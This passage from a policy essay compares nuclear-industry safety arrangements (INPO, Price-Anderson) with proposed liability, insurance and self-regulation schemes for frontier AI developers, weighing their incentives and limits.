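Operators accepted this because one company's accident can damage all the others. The Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, led Germany to close its own nuclear plants. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wrote that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

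The retrospective premium gives operators another reason to watch each other, but probably a weaker one. Lower expected premiums alone would cover INPO's dues only if, about once every 140 years, INPO prevented an accident large enough to trigger the maximum charge.

Reliability may be worth more to them. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Preventing one shutdown per reactor every eight or nine years would therefore cover INPO's dues. Much of what INPO provides benefits the company that pays for it, unlike AI safety research that rivals can copy.

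Operators also risk little by letting outsiders into their plants. Many have been local monopolies whose regulators let them recover their costs from customers, and a better-run plant in another state takes no business from them. Some now compete, but they still share information about equipment failures. INPO keeps its reports confidential, and its members may not use them for competitive advantage. If INPO finds that an operator has not reported a breach of federal rules, it makes sure the federal regulator hears about it.

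### Did INPO make plants safer?

INPO reports that the typical American nuclear plant is available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are close to record lows. It also reports that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and that it is struggling to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures from its 2021 level.

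It is hard to know how much of the good record to credit to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside the scheme for comparison. The regulator also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. The ratings of individual plants are confidential, so outsiders can't study them.

The absence of another major accident proves less than it seems to. Ninety-five reactors running for 45 years add up to about 4,300 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one in 3,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the country would have one about every 32 years on average, but there would still be about a one in four chance of having none in 45 years.

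Events more frequent than meltdowns provide better evidence. Camacho describes a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These findings support the claim that INPO made plants more reliable, which probably makes them safer too, but they don't measure how much INPO reduced the chance of a meltdown.

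Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives INPO much of the credit and calls its inspections far more intrusive than his own agency's. He has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections, so he has a reason to praise INPO. This is another form of crowding out, in which inspections paid for by the industry replace public ones. If AI developers set up their own institute, governments might also use it to justify doing less.

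### Making rivals pay for a disaster

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme that resembles the second layer of Price-Anderson. If an AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman models the scheme on guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that becomes insolvent. Riskier developers would owe more, under a formula that might use their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI.

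Suppose one of five developers causes 400 billion dollars of damage but has only 100 billion. The other four owe the remaining 300 billion. If the formula divides this into shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the largest share is 120 billion dollars and the smallest is 30 billion.

This gives the other four a reason to prevent the disaster. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of happening, and the first developer could halve that chance by spending 1 billion dollars on safety. Doing so would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.5 billion, so it wouldn't spend the money. The other four's combined expected loss would fall by 1.5 billion, so they would gain even if they paid the full 1 billion themselves. But even the one with the largest share would save only 0.6 billion, so none of the four would pay alone.

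Watching a rival is therefore a public good too, and the developers would need a way to share the cost. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for making models safer, or set up a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers. Any of these could fund safety work, but the liability scheme pays only for compensation.

Without effective monitoring, sharing the damage could make developers race faster. In the earlier illustration of the AGI race, five firms put 22 percent of their resources into speed if a disaster costs the firm at fault 100 and the others nothing. They put in 25 percent if it also costs each of the others 50. A firm that let a rival win would still have to pay if the rival caused a disaster, so it would have more reason to try to win itself.

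Another objection is moral hazard, which means taking more risks because others will bear some of the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer at fault spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. He worries that this could destroy a company that was close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful one buy its assets. The law could instead make rivals pay sooner and treat their payments as loans that the developer at fault must repay. He also points out that moral hazard already exists, because a developer can go bankrupt and leave its victims with the rest of the loss. Under his scheme, rivals would bear that loss, and they are better able than the victims to demand more care.

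All this depends on courts finding developers liable. Even nuclear operators can't be sure when courts will hold them liable. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle whether a company that follows federal safety rules can still be liable under state law. Courts in different parts of the country disagree on this question.

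### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make developers pay before any harm occurs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialist mutual insurer. The insurance would have to be compulsory because a company that can escape a large debt through bankruptcy has little reason to insure against it.

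The insurer could refuse cover, inspect its customers and charge careful ones less. Suppose it covers damage of up to 50 billion dollars and estimates a developer's chance of a full claim at 0.5 percent a year. The annual premium would be about 250 million dollars, before the insurer's own costs. If new safeguards halved the chance, the developer would save 125 million dollars a year. That saving gives managers who tend to postpone spending a reason to act now, whereas a retrospective premium might fall due long after they have left.

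Members of a mutual pay for one another's claims, so each developer also has a reason to keep reckless companies out. The insurer monitors the members, so they don't each wait for another to do it. Premiums mainly pay for compensation, but insurers have sometimes funded safety research and lobbied for stricter rules.

Insurers have also failed at this job. Critics cite cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut. The proposal would also ban pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself, because they provide no outside check. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the idea, although he says the company did not fund the research.

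### A supervised industry body

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would pay for it, and it could require tests, such as red-teaming by experts, before they release a model. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Safety researchers on loan from the developers could help write the rules for audits.

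Of the three proposals, this one is closest to INPO, but it would have government backing. Members would want their rivals to obey the rules, because those that paid for testing would otherwise be at a disadvantage against those that didn't. The body would fund testing and inspection, not compensation. Its budget could let it pay market salaries, which government agencies often can't.

Mark accepts that developers might capture the body, but replies that technology companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see, and that a formal process would at least give the government and outsiders a role. This is reasonable, but he leaves many details open, including how many independent directors the board would have and whether they could outvote the developers.

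| Scheme | Who pays, and when | Why firms would watch each other | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Insurance premiums before an accident, and a charge on every reactor after a large one | A rival's accident could cost them up to $166m per reactor | Compensation |
| INPO | Members, every year | One accident could damage the whole industry | Inspection, training and advice |
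| Shared residual liability | Other developers, after a disaster | They would owe what the developer at fault couldn't pay | Compensation |
| Compulsory mutual insurance | Insured developers, every year | Claims would raise everyone's premiums | Compensation and monitoring, perhaps research |
| Supervised industry body | Member developers, every year | Rivals could gain by skipping tests | Rules, testing and inspection |

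None of the AI schemes guarantees money for long-term safety research. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes subsidising that research directly through tax credits, at the public's expense. It uses INPO to argue that an industry can develop a safety culture before the law demands one. But INPO was formed after a frightening accident, and its members face penalties, which a tax credit doesn't impose.

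### How far the comparison holds

The small number of leading AI developers makes it easier to copy INPO, because they could agree on common standards more easily than the owners of nuclear plants could. The oil spill commission thought INPO's model would be harder to apply to oil companies, partly because American nuclear plants then had only 26 owners.

Sharing a large bill is also riskier with so few developers. Price-Anderson divides the bill among 95 reactors and limits the annual payment for each. In the five-developer example, only four companies are left to pay, and if the bill bankrupts one, the other three owe even more. A safety scheme would need a similar annual limit if one disaster could otherwise bankrupt several careful companies.

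Nuclear plants also change slowly, so what an inspector learns at one plant stays useful at others for years. AI developers release new models every few months, and an inspection every two years would miss most of them. INPO's constant monitoring is a better example, and evaluators embedded in each AI company could do something similar. Friedman replies more generally that developers know their own technology better than regulators do and can respond faster. That is a good reason to let developers choose the methods, but a weaker reason to trust them to judge the results.

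Rivalry is a more serious obstacle. An OpenAI researcher who spent a week inside Anthropic could learn how to build a better model, whereas a nuclear engineer can inspect another company's plant without learning much that would take away its customers. Friedman notes that large American law firms compete fiercely and still insure each other through mutuals, which shows that rivals can share financial risk, but not that they would reveal their most valuable secrets to one another. An AI institute would probably have to rely on its own inspectors, with long bans on working for a competitor, instead of borrowing staff as INPO does.

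Some rivals may refuse to join. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the regulator would oversee very small commercial reactors. Oklo, a startup backed by Sam Altman, hoped to join. Devanney, a critic of INPO, writes that the big utilities control it and are unlikely to welcome new competitors. Reckless newcomers might likewise stay out of a voluntary AI institute, and established developers might write rules that exclude careful newcomers.

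Inspectors also need to know which problems to look for. Nuclear operators have long records of equipment failures and emergency shutdowns, which can warn of something worse, but nobody knows which small failures of an AI model best predict a catastrophe. The formula in Friedman's scheme avoids this difficulty by using computing power and revenue. However, two developers with the same computing power and revenue would owe the same share even if one tested its models much more thoroughly. To reward care, the formula would need ratings from inspectors, much as nuclear insurers use INPO's.

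Antitrust law is easier to deal with. Friedman thinks a court would probably uphold a genuine agreement on safety practices, and suggests the law creating the scheme could include an explicit exemption. The exemption would have to be narrow, because developers could also use meetings about safety to delay products or keep prices high. Government supervision, as in Mark's proposal, would make such collusion harder.

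No scheme that depends on payment after the event could cover the largest losses, and if AI killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States 16 trillion dollars, and an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. Anthropic had about 237 billion dollars after its share sale, or 1.5 percent of that amount. Selling the company would raise more, but its shares would probably be worth much less after such a disaster.

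Friedman accepts that his scheme is not a panacea but argues that it would make developers responsible for more of the damage than they are now. That could matter for a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. For anything much larger, developers would have to pay for prevention, so INPO is a more useful model than Price-Anderson. Operators created INPO only after Three Mile Island frightened them. After the attack on Hugging Face, AI developers promised to admit evaluators, but they have not set up a common body to inspect and rate them all.
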